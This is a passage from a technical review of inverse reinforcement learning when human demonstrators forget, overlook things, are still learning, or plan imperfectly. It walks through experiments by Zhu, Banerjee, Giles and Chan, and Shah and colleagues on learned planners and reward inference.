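Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, fit the reward and the beliefs simultaneously, with a prior on how accurate the demonstrator's beliefs are. In the office worker example, a strong prior in favour of accuracy would favour the explanation that the worker knows about the door and dislikes the room, whether or not that is true. Wei and colleagues found that such a prior makes the resulting policy robust, and their algorithms outperformed earlier ones on simulated robots. But a robust policy doesn't show that the method correctly separated the demonstrator's beliefs from their wants.

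Economists who study competing firms also have to separate beliefs from payoffs. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) describes work by Aguirregabiria and Magesan on how McDonald's and Burger King chose their number of stores in the UK. They proved that an observer can recover both a firm's beliefs and its payoffs if some variable is known not to affect one part of the model and the observer already has good estimates of the beliefs at two values of that variable. They found that Burger King's beliefs were biased, and that assuming unbiased beliefs understated how much competition mattered to the firms.

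### Forgetting

A person can also start with a correct belief and then forget it. *More than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2026) gives the example of someone who looks for their phone in several odd places because they have forgotten where they left it. The paper models a person whose memory of past observations decays, but who applies Bayes' rule correctly to whatever they still remember.

The test is a simulated T-shaped maze. An object in the bottom room, such as a ball, shows which of the two arms at the top contains the reward. The agent has to look at the object, remember it and walk to the matching arm. It earns more if it arrives sooner. At every step, the agent forgets each sighting of the object with probability θ.

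With θ = 0.4, an agent still remembers a sighting after three steps with probability 0.6³, or about 22%. If it looks for three steps in a row, the chance that it remembers at least one of the sightings three steps after the last look is about 37%. Waiting in front of the object is therefore sensible for a forgetful agent, but would waste time for an agent that doesn't forget.

Zhu and colleagues trained agents with different values of θ. With perfect memory, the agent glanced at the object and went straight to the correct arm. At θ = 0.4 it stayed to look more times, and at 0.7 it set off, forgot, and went back to check. At θ = 1 it ignored the object and guessed. Each agent planned around its own forgetfulness, much as a sophisticated agent plans around temptation. The model doesn't cover people who overestimate their memory. They would glance once, leave confidently and then have to guess.

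The observer has to infer θ and the current contents of the person's memory together. Listing every possible memory is hopeless, because the number grows explosively with time. Zhu and colleagues instead use a nested particle filter, which represents a probability distribution by a manageable number of weighted guesses:

1. Keep a set of guesses for θ, and for each one keep a set of guesses about what the person now remembers.
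2. After each new observation, add it to every guessed memory and then erase sightings at random at the rate θ.
3. Work out what a person with each memory would believe, and how probable the action they actually took would then be.
4. Give more weight to the memories that made the action probable, and to the values of θ whose memories did so.

If the agent has just seen the ball and turns back to look again, guesses in which it still remembers the ball get less weight, and so do values of θ at which such memories usually last.

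After 100 steps, the average estimate of θ was within 0.01 of its true value, and most of the improvement came in the first 20 to 30 steps. In one run with a true value of 0.4, the filter took a while to distinguish 0.4 from 0.6 because the two values lead to similar actions.

This accuracy depends on how much the observer knew. Zhu and colleagues gave the method the reward, the maze and the form of the memory decay. The true θ was always one of eleven values. All the users were simulated, and they followed the same policies that the method used to interpret them. Under these conditions, a repeated look can only be a sign of forgetting, but an observer who didn't know the reward might think the agent liked the bottom room. At θ = 1, the reward would be impossible to recover, because an agent that wanted the matching arm and one that wanted the other arm would both skip the object and guess.

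Zhu and colleagues also trained an assistant that could do nothing, remind the user of what they had seen, or tell them where to go, with a larger penalty for more direct help. It mostly left users alone when θ was 0.3 or less. It gave moderately forgetful users reminders, often just before the turn, and relied more on direct instructions when θ was 0.9 or more, since those users would forget a reminder immediately. The assistant already had the goal's location, so it only had to learn what kind of help to give.

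### What a driver notices

In the model by Banerjee and colleagues, the person's picture is accurate as far as it goes but leaves things out. A driver chooses a set C of objects to attend to, then drives optimally as if nothing else existed. The probability of choosing a set is

$$P(C|s) \propto \exp\Big(V(s,\pi_C) - |C| + \sum_i \lambda_i\,\phi_i(s,C)\Big)$$

V is the reward the driver can actually expect after planning with only those objects in mind. |C| is the number of objects, so each one adds a penalty of 1. The φ terms count the objects of each type in the set, and each weight λ represents the driver's habit of noticing or ignoring that type. Someone who learned to drive in North Dakota might have a high λ for ice, while someone who learned in southern California might have a low one.

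In Banerjee and colleagues' small grid simulation, DrivingWorld, a driver earns 100 for reaching the goal and loses 100 for hitting a parked car, which also ends the trip. A car on ice slips to one side or the other with a total probability of 0.4. If noticing a harmless patch of ice improves the trip by 4, a driver with λ = −10 for ice notices it with odds of e^(4−1−10), or about 1 to 1,100. If a parked car stands on one side of the patch, the driver has a 20% chance of sliding into it, losing 100 and missing the 100 for reaching the goal. Noticing the patch is then worth 40, so the driver almost certainly sees it. A driver with λ = −100 misses both patches. The simulated drivers in DrivingWorld did much the same. The moderately biased one drove over the first patch and avoided the second, and the strongly biased one drove over both.

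To recover the weights, the observer averages the probability of a recorded trip over all the sets the driver might have had in mind, as Jacob and colleagues averaged over search budgets. Banerjee and colleagues did this for 1,000 simulated drivers, with 125 trips each and weights between −50 and 50. They recovered the weights for ice and cones well, but not the weight for parked cars. The penalty for overlooking a parked car can reach 200, which outweighs any habit in that range. Drivers therefore notice parked cars whatever their λ is, so the observer learns least about inattention to the things that are most dangerous to overlook.

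They also checked whether IRL could explain an inattentive driver without modelling attention. They gave the IRL method the true reward and let it fit the noise, the discount factor and added bonuses for driving on ice. The best fit was still poor. The real driver crossed two patches between cones about equally often, while the fitted one mostly crossed only the first and sometimes missed the goal. The poor predictions here show that the planner model is wrong, whereas in the office example the wrong model never predicts badly. The small choice of bonuses may be partly responsible for the poor fit, since a reward with a separate bonus for each patch would probably have come closer.

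The largest experiment used ten recorded traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The other vehicles followed their recorded paths, but the driver under study was a trained network that could see only one of them at a time. Banerjee and colleagues simulated 215 such drivers with different habits, such as attending to cars on a collision course. They recovered the habits reliably from 80 short trips per driver, about 12 minutes of driving. However, the inattention was simulated, and they used the same network to generate the trips and to infer the habits from them.

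The reward was known throughout, and the researchers leave inferring rewards and attention together to later work, along with modelling drivers who notice something halfway through a trip. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026), a theoretical economics paper, gives some reason for optimism about joint inference. It studies people who weigh the benefit of information against the effort of getting it. In the simplest case, an observer can infer this effort and part of people's utility from their choices, even if their beliefs are wrong and unknown to the observer. The observer can recover the rest of the utility only partly without knowing something about those beliefs.

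### People who are still finding out what they like

Unlike these demonstrators, some people are still learning what they want. Someone who has just started watching films may try several genres before discovering that they like thrillers, so their early choices don't yet reflect their taste. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) calls inferring preferences from such choices the inverse bandit problem. A bandit is a set of options with unknown average payoffs, like a row of slot machines, and the observer must infer the payoffs by watching someone who is still learning them.

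Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, found that in some small examples a person who is still learning reveals more about their preferences than an expert does. In the simplest example, button A usually gives an apple and button B usually gives a banana, but with probability ε the fruits are swapped. The observer wants to know which fruit the person prefers.

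Suppose the preferred fruit is worth 1 and the other −1, and β = 2. An expert who knows ε assigns the two buttons values of 1 − 2ε and −(1 − 2ε). At ε = 0.1, one typical press multiplies the observer's odds on the right fruit by about 25. At ε = 0.4 it multiplies them by only 2.2, and at ε = 0.5 the expert presses at random because both buttons have the same value.

A learner starts with no opinion, so their first press is uninformative. If they take the first result at face value, they return to the same button 88% of the time after a fruit they like and 12% of the time after one they don't. The second press therefore typically multiplies the odds by 7.4, whatever ε is. When the buttons are useless, the learner is wrong to think that the button mattered, but the observer can use this mistake to infer which fruit they wanted.

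The advantage also appeared in some larger simulations, but not all. Giles and Chan built an environment in which a noisily rational expert acted identically under four different rewards, but a learner's behaviour still revealed the true one. In a 5 × 5 grid, learners were more informative than experts at β = 2 but less informative at β = 10. In small random environments, each trip by a learner gave the observer less information than an expert's trip, but the whole series gave more. A learner responds to many different experiences over the series, whereas an expert repeatedly solves the same problem well.

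The observer has to know that the demonstrator is learning. When Giles and Chan treated a learner in the grid as a settled expert, the probability of the true reward after 181 trips was barely above its initial 4%. An approximately correct learning rule was often good enough. With one setting of the learner, the true reward still had a probability of at least 20% under a wide range of wrong guesses about how the learner credited later rewards to earlier actions. The demonstrators in these tests were simulated, and the learning rule was largely given, so the observer only had to infer the reward from a short list.

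In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can guarantee without knowing the rule by which a person learns. The observer sees the person's actions but not their rewards, and the result depends on which of two assumptions holds.

The weaker assumption is that the person is a no-regret learner, which means that their average loss compared with always taking the best option shrinks towards zero. An observer can then identify the best option about as well as the learner does by predicting that it is the learner's latest choice. But no observer is guaranteed to learn more than that. A person who watches only thrillers from the first day has no regret whether they like only thrillers or like every genre equally. Their choices are the same in both cases, so an observer can't tell from them how the person would rank comedies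 against documentaries.

The stronger assumption is that the person chooses by the Boltzmann formula with a fixed β, using estimates that converge to the true rewards. The observer can then work backwards from p(a), the share of choices that went to each option:

$$R(a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\log p(a) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a'} \log p(a')\Big)$$

where |A| is the number of options and the rewards add up to zero. Shares of 50%, 30% and 20% at β = 1 give rewards of about 0.48, −0.04 and −0.44. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error of this method shrinks to zero as long as the person keeps choosing every option reasonably often. The error has one part from the limited number of choices and another from the learner's own early mistakes. Both grow when some option is rarely chosen. For two options at β = 2, with the rarer one chosen a tenth of the time and a learner whose total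 error after t choices is at most √t, the bound after 10,000 choices is still about 0.6, although the rewards differ by only 1.1. The actual error would normally be much smaller.

The two papers are compatible. Giles and Chan knew how each experience should change the next choice, so they could use those changes as evidence. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use only long-run frequencies, which early learning makes less accurate. Their positive result also requires a person who never stops making random mistakes. As they point out, Boltzmann choice doesn't model exploration or capture the limits of human planning.

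*Learning from a Bandit Learner* (Petriconi, Menet and Vernade, 2026) has the more modest aim of inferring the learner's current opinion of each option. It studies learners that choose an option more often if it seems good or if they are unsure about it. An observer who knows the learner's initial uncertainty and how variable the payoffs are can calculate how unsure the learner is now from which options they have tried. The observer can then infer from the frequency of each choice how much worse the learner thinks one option is than another. This works while the learner is still exploring, but once they settle on a favourite, very different opinions of the alternatives produce almost the same behaviour. The observer also needs good estimates of the choice probabilities, so in one simulation the learner made at least 500 choices between updates, which few people would do.

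The true payoffs are harder to recover. Petriconi and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Guo and colleagues that applies when the observer knows the learning rule exactly. An efficient learner tries an inferior option only about log T times in T rounds, so the error in the observer's payoff estimates can't shrink faster than 1/√(log T). Going from a thousand rounds to a million would lower that limit by less than a third.

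The café walker who never tries the far café violates both assumptions that Abdel Sadek and colleagues make. If the far trip is worth 3 and the near one 1, the walker loses 2 at every lunch, so their average regret never shrinks, and their estimate of the far café never improves. An observer who relied on either assumption would conclude that the near café was the favourite. But the observer can also see from the visits that the walker's opinion of the far café isn't based on experience, which is a decent reason for an assistant to suggest going there once.

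## Can a neural network learn the whole planner?

The methods described so far require someone to choose which fault to look for, such as a short horizon, a poor memory or a weakness for donuts. Shah and colleagues tried to remove that choice by training a neural network to act as the whole planner. In principle, the network could learn from the data even a fault that nobody had thought of. The demonstrators were simulated and had known rewards, so this is the most direct test of whether learning a planner improves the inferred reward.

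### Assumptions in place of a list of biases

A network that can represent any planner can also represent one that ignores the reward or seeks the worst outcome. Shah and colleagues therefore need some assumptions, though they wanted weaker ones than assuming a particular bias. They always assume that the demonstrator plans the same way in similar environments. They also assume either that the demonstrator is close to optimal or that the observer already knows the reward in some of the tasks.

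The assumption that a person plans the same way in every task is a strong one, because people use different rules of thumb for different tasks. Someone who plans holidays well may plan lunch badly. Mathematically, though, the assumption rules out very little, because a planner that follows one rule on one map and another rule on the next is still a single planner. Shah told Filan that he couldn't write down a formal definition of "the same". In practice, the researchers fit one network to all the tasks, with a small penalty on large weights, and rely on the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions.

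Preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out the negated pair from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, which combines a perfectly bad planner with the opposite reward. Assuming that the demonstrator plans near-optimally rules it out, and so does knowing some of the rewards. For example, an observer who knows that someone wants to reach the café and sees them walk towards it can tell that they aren't a perfectly bad planner.

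### A network built like a planning algorithm

To fit a planner by gradient descent, the observer must be able to calculate how its predicted actions would change if any weight or any reward changed slightly. Shah and colleagues used a value iteration network (VIN), a design introduced by Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Value Iteration Networks*. It copies the structure of value iteration, a standard algorithm for solving the Bellman equation. Value iteration starts with a value of zero for every state and repeats two steps:

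$$Q_n(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\,V_n(s'), \qquad V_{n+1}(s) = \max_a Q_n(s,a)$$

On a grid, one move reaches only neighbouring squares, so the sum over next states is a weighted sum over a small patch of the map. Image-recognition networks use the same calculation, called a convolution, to detect edges in a photograph. A VIN has one set of convolution weights for each action, which take the place of the discounted transition probabilities. At each square, the network then takes the largest result over the actions, which gives a new map of values. It repeats both steps K times and turns the final Q values into a probability for each action.

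The weights don't have to match the real transition probabilities, so the network can represent some planning faults. An overconfident demonstrator underestimates the chance of slipping sideways, and a VIN can imitate this by giving the intended square too much weight. There is no similarly obvious way for the network to represent hyperbolic discounting. Shah told Filan that his networks probably couldn't express the simulated biases exactly but could come very close.

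Reusing the same weights in every pass reduces the amount of data the network needs. Tamar and colleagues trained VINs on examples of optimal routes and tested them on new 16 × 16 maps with random obstacles. The VINs reached the goal 99.3% of the time, compared with 87.6% for an ordinary convolutional network. When each pass had its own weights, success fell to 95.6% with all the training data and 91.9% with a fifth of it.

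The number of passes matters because each pass spreads information by only about one square. Suppose the only reward on a map is 10, collected once, at a square twelve moves from the demonstrator, and γ = 0.9. The first pass gives that square a value of 10, the second gives its neighbours 9, and the third gives their neighbours 8.1. After ten passes, the values around the demonstrator are still zero, so the network can't use them to choose a direction.

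Tamar and colleagues chose K in proportion to the size of the map, and in one experiment used 20 passes on a 16 × 16 grid. Shah and colleagues used 10 on a 14 × 14 grid, so their network was somewhat short-sighted regardless of the demonstrator. Shah said he suspected this in the interview with Filan. He also said that after the network learned poorly, he tried to work out by hand which weights would make it plan optimally. He found that no such weights existed in the original design, so he added a layer to the part that processes the reward, and training then went much better.

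### Training the planner, the reward or both

Write f for the network, θ for its weights, and w_i and r_i for the map and reward of task i. The network predicts a policy f_θ(w_i, r_i), and Shah and colleagues measure how far this is from the demonstrator's policy π_i with the cross-entropy loss:

$$L(\theta, R) = -\sum_i \sum_s \sum_a \pi_i(a|s)\,\log f_\theta(w_i, r_i)(a|s)$$

R stands for the whole list of rewards. The loss is large when the network gives a low probability to actions that the demonstrator takes. Gradient descent can reduce it in three ways:

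- **Train the planner.** Hold the rewards fixed and adjust the weights θ.
- **Train the reward.** Hold the weights fixed and adjust the rewards R.
- **Train jointly.** Adjust the weights and the rewards at the same time.

Training the reward is less familiar because it works backwards from the planner's output, the policy, to its input, the reward. On a 14 × 14 grid, a reward is a list of 196 numbers, one per square. Suppose the network predicts that the demonstrator will turn left at a junction, but they turn right. The gradient shows which numbers to raise and which to lower to make a right turn more probable. The procedure changes them all slightly and repeats until the predicted policy is as close to the demonstrator's as it can get.

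Algorithm 1 is for an observer who knows some of the rewards:

1. Train the planner on the tasks with known rewards.
2. Freeze it, and train the reward on the remaining tasks.

Algorithm 2 is for an observer who knows none of them but assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal:

1. Generate random maps and rewards, and calculate the optimal policy for each.
2. Train the planner to imitate those optimal policies.
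3. Freeze it, and train the reward on the real demonstrator's policies to get a first estimate.
4. Starting from that planner and those rewards, train both jointly on the same policies.

The last step of Algorithm 2 starts the planner near the optimum but doesn't force it to stay there. It relies on gradient descent's tendency to find a good solution close to its starting point. How strongly this favours near-optimal planners depends on details such as how long the training runs and how large its steps are. Filan suggested penalizing the planner's distance from the optimal weights instead. Shah agreed that this would probably be easier to control, and said he had used initialization because it was the first thing he tried and it seemed to work.

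### Twelve simulated demonstrators

Shah and colleagues generated random 14 × 14 grids in which at least half the squares were open and seven had a reward that wasn't zero. The demonstrator could move in four directions or stay put, and a move sometimes slipped sideways. There were six ways of planning:

- an optimal planner;
- a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter;
- a myopic planner with a short horizon;
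- an overconfident planner, which expects its moves to succeed more often than they do;
- an underconfident planner, which expects them to succeed less often.

Each came in two versions, one that always took the action it rated best and one that chose actions by the Boltzmann formula, for a total of twelve demonstrators.

The observer received 8,000 complete policies from each demonstrator, each for a different map. Algorithm 1 used 7,000 of them with their rewards to learn the planner, then inferred the rewards for the other 1,000. Algorithm 2 used all 8,000 without rewards, plus 7,000 policies from a simulated optimal agent. A complete policy includes the demonstrator's choice at every open square, so the 8,000 policies covered at least 784,000 positions. No one could collect that many choices from a person, but the algorithms can also work with recorded routes.

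To measure the benefit of learning the planner, Shah and colleagues also trained the same kind of network to imitate either an optimal or a Boltzmann-rational agent, then froze it and used it to infer rewards. These networks have the same technical weaknesses as the learned planners, but they assume a fixed model of the demonstrator. The last comparison replaced the network with soft value iteration, which is differentiable because it uses a smooth maximum, as in Reddy and colleagues' softened Bellman equation. For two actions worth 3 and 1, the smooth maximum is about 3.13 instead of 3.

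The score is the true reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred reward, as a share of the maximum possible. A random reward scores about zero, since good and bad squares roughly balance. Shah told Filan that the score depends mostly on finding the best square, so an inferred reward can be quite wrong about the other six and still score well.

### Matching the noise and learning the bias

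Over all twelve demonstrators, the learned planners did better than the fixed assumptions. The averages for noise-free and noisy demonstrators in this table are calculated from Shah and colleagues' individual results:

| Method | Noise-free (%) | Noisy (%) | All twelve (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network assuming an optimal demonstrator | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Network assuming a Boltzmann-rational one | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
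| Algorithm 1, with known rewards | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Optimal start, planner and reward trained in turn | 84.2 | 85.8 | 85.0 |
| Optimal start, planner and reward trained jointly | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Soft value iteration, without a network | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

Much of the advantage of learning the planner comes from matching the demonstrator's noise level. Assuming that the demonstrator is optimal works about as well as learning the planner when the demonstrator makes no random errors, but often fails badly when it does. Assuming Boltzmann rationality does about 12 points worse than assuming optimality when there is no noise. A learned planner does reasonably well in both cases because it is fitted to data that reflect how noisy the demonstrator is.

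An observer who could tell only whether a demonstrator was noisy would average 85.7% by choosing the better of the two fixed assumptions in each case. That is about what the methods without known rewards achieved. Noisy demonstrators would also be easy to identify, since a complete policy includes the probability of every action.

Algorithm 1 still beats this observer by an average of 3.8 points, and nearly all of that gain comes from two of the twelve demonstrators. It recovers 98.5% of the reward for the noisy naive discounter, compared with 77.3% for the Boltzmann assumption, and 98.8% for the noisy sophisticated discounter, compared with 74.5%. Its gains and losses on the other ten almost cancel out.

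These two results are the best evidence that the network learned something useful about a bias, but noise may have contributed. Hyperbolic discounting shrinks distant rewards, which also makes a Boltzmann chooser act more randomly, so the network could have gained partly by learning that these demonstrators were noisier than the standard model predicted. A Boltzmann model with a fitted β would have helped to separate the two effects. Results for the noise-free discounters suggest that the network did learn some of the bias, because Algorithm 1 still beat the assumption of optimality by 4.7 points for the naive one and 4.3 for the sophisticated one.

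Without known rewards, the gain on the noisy discounters largely disappears. Joint training from an optimal start recovered 75.8% for the naive discounter and 77.0% for the sophisticated one, about the same as the Boltzmann assumption. Training the planner and the reward alternately did slightly better, at 82.5% and 80.1%.

Shah told Filan that he had expected known rewards to help much more than they did on average. Apart from the two noisy discounters, Algorithm 1 scored slightly lower than joint training from an optimal start. Shah and colleagues think this is because Algorithm 1 doesn't start from an optimal planner, which would have been a good first guess for most of these demonstrators. An observer could start from an optimal planner and then train it on the known rewards, but Shah and colleagues don't report testing that combination.

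### Why assuming optimality did so well

An observer who assumes perfect planning can recover 86% of the reward even when the demonstrator is a naive hyperbolic discounter. Shah and colleagues suggest that this happens because a biased demonstrator often ends up at the best square anyway. The observer sees where the demonstrator stops, and knowing the best square is nearly enough for a good score.

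Seeing complete policies makes this even easier. The myopic demonstrator ignores a large reward on the far side of the map, but its policy also includes what it would do if it started next to that reward. Similarly, the café walker's complete policy would show that they go into the far café whenever they are standing outside it, which an observer who saw only the daily walk from the office would never learn. Soft value iteration still did worse on the myopic demonstrator than on the other noise-free ones, recovering 87.5% of its reward compared with at least 96% for each of the others.

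The test therefore probably understates how much a planning fault can mislead an observer in everyday life, where people's mistakes often keep them from what they would like best. It may also understate the benefit of learning the fault. But the network would be much harder to train with only a few recorded routes.

### Does planner error outweigh the benefit?

Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning the planner "is dwarfed by the loss" from replacing an exact planner with a network. Their main evidence comes from the optimal demonstrator, where soft value iteration recovered 98.1% of its reward and Algorithm 1 recovered 86.9%. An optimal demonstrator has no faults to learn, so the difference of about 11 percentage points comes from the network.

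The paper's text gives 86.2% as the corresponding figure for Algorithm 2, which it defines as training the planner and the reward jointly. The full table lists 86.2% under coordinate ascent, which trains the two in turn, and gives 88.5% for joint training. Either the text or the table has the wrong label. The mistake is more likely in the text, because it also states that joint training did better than coordinate ascent, which agrees with the table. The loss would be about 10 or 12 points, depending on which figure is right, and the conclusion is the same either way.

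The claim is right for noise-free demonstrators. Across the five of them with a planning fault, Algorithm 1 averaged 0.1 points better than the network that assumed optimality, and soft value iteration averaged 8.9 points better. Soft value iteration modeled how all five planned incorrectly, but it still beat the learned planner every time.

Algorithm 1 did better than soft value iteration, however, for five of the six noisy demonstrators, and slightly worse for the underconfident one. When the demonstrator's only fault was Boltzmann noise, Algorithm 1 recovered 91.4% of the reward and soft value iteration recovered 8.7%. Algorithm 1's average over all twelve demonstrators was nearly 18 points higher, so the overall averages don't support the claim.

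That isn't a fair defence of the network either, because soft value iteration was never given the right noise model. The published results don't include the obvious comparison, an exact planner that assumes Boltzmann rationality. Shah told Filan that an observer willing to assume Boltzmann rationality would do better without the network. This seems likely for the demonstrator with only Boltzmann noise. For the noisy naive discounter, Algorithm 1 already recovered 98.5%, so the network's errors can't have lowered the result by more than 1.5 points, and an exact planner with the wrong bias could easily have done worse.

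Shah and colleagues expected the balance to shift as differentiable planners improved. *Scaling up and Stabilizing Differentiable Planning with Implicit Differentiation* (2022) addresses one of the limits on VINs. Planning further ahead requires more passes, and ordinary training then has to calculate gradients back through every one of them. Value iteration eventually settles at values v that satisfy v = f(v, r, θ), where f is a single pass. Implicit differentiation uses this equation to get the gradient directly:

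$$\frac{\partial v}{\partial r} = \Big(I - \frac{\partial f}{\partial v}\Big)^{-1}\frac{\partial f}{\partial r}$$

Here I is the identity matrix. The formula uses only the final values, regardless of how many passes produced them, so an observer could run enough passes to cover the whole map without making the gradients harder to calculate. This would remove the short-sightedness built into the network, but not necessarily the errors that come from learning its weights.

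### Good predictions from a worthless reward

To test how much the optimal start mattered, Shah and colleagues instead started the planner and the rewards from random values. Across the twelve demonstrators, the inferred rewards then scored −3.9% of the maximum with coordinate ascent and 2.6% with joint training, about the same as guessing.

The fits still predicted behaviour. Shah and colleagues moved the walls, kept the rewards the same, and measured how often each planner-reward pair predicted the demonstrator's action on the new map. These are the results for the optimal demonstrator:

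| Method | Actions predicted (%) | Reward recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training, random start | 72.4 | 2.6 |
| Joint training, optimal start | 63.6 | 88.5 |
| Coordinate ascent, random start | 63.0 | −4.2 |
| Coordinate ascent, optimal start | 62.8 | 86.2 |
| Algorithm 1 | 62.0 | 86.9 |
| Network assuming optimality | 61.3 | 87.3 |
| Network assuming Boltzmann rationality | 59.8 | 73.9 |
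| Soft value iteration | 25.7 | 98.1 |

Joint training from a random start predicted the optimal demonstrator most accurately but learned a worthless reward, while soft value iteration learned the best reward despite predicting least accurately. These two methods had the highest and lowest accuracy, respectively, for all twelve demonstrators. In the two coordinate-ascent rows, accuracy is practically the same, but one reward is worth 90 points more than the other.

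An observer who picked the model with the best predictions would therefore have picked one of the worst rewards. Testing on new data wouldn't have prevented this, because the accuracy figures already come from maps with different walls. Accuracy is also a crude measure here because several actions are often equally good, so even a correct model can choose one that is scored as wrong. That may account for some of soft value iteration's poor score, which is little better than the 20% expected from guessing among five actions. But Shah and colleagues don't explain why soft value iteration would be affected so much more than the other methods.

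Joint training from a random start scored 2.6%, with the same margin of error, for all twelve demonstrators. If the inferred rewards had adapted meaningfully to the behaviour, they should have differed at least slightly between a myopic demonstrator and an optimal one. They most likely stayed close to their random starting values, while the network fitted the behaviour by adjusting its weights. This is an inference from the table, since Shah and colleagues don't report what the inferred rewards looked like. The network may have learned habits that work on most maps, such as how routes bend around walls, or it may have encoded each task's policy in tiny changes to the reward.

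The scores also suggest that the degenerate explanations the fits found were closer to a planner that mostly ignores the true reward than to one that tries to minimize it. If some runs had found the correct reward and others its negative, the average would again be near zero, but individual runs would have scored strongly positive or strongly negative. The reported margin for joint training is only 3.7 points over ten runs, much too small for that.

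Tamar and colleagues had already seen a milder version of the same problem without inferring any rewards. On 28 × 28 maps, one of their standard networks predicted single moves better than the VIN, with a loss of 0.09 against 0.11. But it reached the goal only 76.6% of the time, compared with 97% for the VIN. They explain that the VIN's errors fell mostly on less important parts of the route, whereas the standard network learned the easy moves and failed at the whole task. The average error over single moves misses this difference because it counts a harmless detour the same as a wrong turn that prevents the network from reaching the goal.

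### Learning the reward without a planner

If the observer has thousands of tasks with known rewards, they may not need to model the planner. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to predict the reward directly from behaviour. This avoids the last step of Algorithm 1, which learns how rewards lead to behaviour and then has to run that model backwards for each new task.

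Schwarzer and colleagues reran the gridworld test with the original VIN code and 30 trials instead of 10. Their network received the demonstrator's complete policy and the positions of the walls, and predicted the reward of every square. They used the same 7,000 tasks with known rewards and set aside 2,000 of them to choose the best version of the network. The network scored close to the maximum and matched or beat Algorithm 1 for every demonstrator.

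This result also bears on the dispute about planner error. If one network can recover nearly the whole reward from these policies, the policies must contain the necessary information, and Algorithm 1 lost points mostly because of the VIN or the difficulty of running it backwards, as Shah and colleagues had argued. Schwarzer and colleagues conjecture the same explanation. Since they kept the original VIN, their test doesn't show how well Algorithm 1 would do with a better planner.

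When behaviour is ambiguous, the network infers an average of the rewards that could explain it. Suppose that, among the training examples of people who always visit the near café, three in four think the far café's coffee is worth 4, and one in four thinks it is worth 8 but never looked that far. A network trained to minimize squared error will infer 5 for the next such person. Subtracting 5 for the five-minute walk makes the trip to the far café worth 0, so an assistant would recommend the near café, where the trip is worth 1. This recommendation is right for three in four of these people. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a sufficiently flexible network, no other method given the same behaviour can do better on average. The proof works because the expected return of any fixed plan is proportional to the reward, so the best plan for the average reward is also the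 best plan on average.

The guarantee requires new people to resemble those in the training data. If the training examples came from a town where everyone knew both cafés, the network would learn that people who go to the near one don't care for the far one. It would then infer the same about a newcomer who had never heard of the far café. The known rewards play the same role here as a normative assumption.

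Schwarzer and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated robot arm. In one task, the arm had to pick up an object and carry it to a target, but the demonstrator only gestured towards the target and never touched the object. A score of 1 means the object was at the target throughout, and 0 means no progress. Robots trained on the inferred reward scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for those trained on the true reward, and standard imitation methods scored zero or less. In another test, the demonstrator circled the point opposite the target. An observer who assumed the demonstrator was near-optimal would have sent the robot to the wrong side, but the network learned from the known rewards that the target was on the opposite side.

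The method needed a lot of labelled data to do this, usually 1,280 tasks with 10,000 reward-labelled states each. With 80 tasks and 100 labelled states per task, the score on the circling demonstrations fell from 0.93 to 0.50 for reaching a target, and from 0.78 to 0.02 for picking up and placing an object. Most failures occurred where the labelled states didn't cover every situation the robot might explore. The network then sometimes gave high rewards to useless states, and the robot learned to seek them out.

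Supervised reward inference replaces Algorithm 1 but not Algorithm 2, since it can't learn from tasks whose rewards nobody knows. It also doesn't produce a model of the demonstrator, so an assistant couldn't use it to predict which mistakes a person will make next.

### Starting from competent behaviour

Other researchers have used the idea behind Algorithm 2 to predict what people will do. In *Optimal Behavior Prior*, Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022) point out that a model with random starting weights effectively begins by predicting that people act at random, so it uses scarce human data just to learn the task. They instead train an agent to play well with copies of itself, then use its weights as the starting point for a model of human players.

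The tests used simulated people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players prepare meals together. Models that started from competent play needed far less data and worked in kitchens they hadn't seen. Assistants trained with these models also cooperated better than the alternatives. Assistants trained with ordinary imitation models did worse than agents that had practised only with themselves.

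This supports starting from near-optimal behaviour to predict people, but Yang and colleagues didn't infer any rewards. Better predictions wouldn't by themselves mean a better reward, since in the gridworlds the optimal start made the joint fit's predictions worse but improved the reward it inferred.

Shah and colleagues thought that, for the foreseeable future, the best approach would lie between learning everything and assuming a particular bias. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) propose one such compromise in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*. The usual Boltzmann model draws each action separately, so it can't explain twenty visits in a row to the worse café. Their model instead assigns probabilities to whole policies, with better policies more probable.

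In a simple version with β = 1, the café walker chooses once between "always go near", worth 1, and "always go far", worth 3, and then sticks to that choice. The walker picks the near café with a probability of about 12%. Because the walker chooses only once, twenty near visits in a row are as probable as one, so the observer no longer has to conclude from the repetition that the near café is better. The observer can predict the next nineteen lunches from the first, without naming the bias or training on thousands of examples.

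Laidlaw and Dragan found that their model predicted people's behaviour and supported cooperation with them as well as imitation learning did, using far less data. It also adapts to a person during a single episode. But they tested only prediction and cooperation, not whether the model would recover better rewards. In the café example, the repeated visits would still lead an observer to favour the near café, by odds of about 7 to 1 if the observer considers only the true values and the swapped ones. That is a much milder error than the usual Boltzmann model's near-certainty, but seeing more lunches wouldn't correct it.

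## When is it enough to assume near-optimal behaviour?

Learning a planner takes a lot of data, which an observer who assumes near-optimal behaviour doesn't need. Whether the assumption is sensible depends on how far a wrong planner model moves the inferred reward from the true one. In an example from Steinhardt and Evans, someone travels to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes the person knew the opening hours will infer that they wanted something else, such as a walk. An assistant relying on that inference would suggest a park to someone who wanted a drink. In another example, a person keeps forgetting passwords, and an observer of their key-presses concludes that the person likes resetting them.

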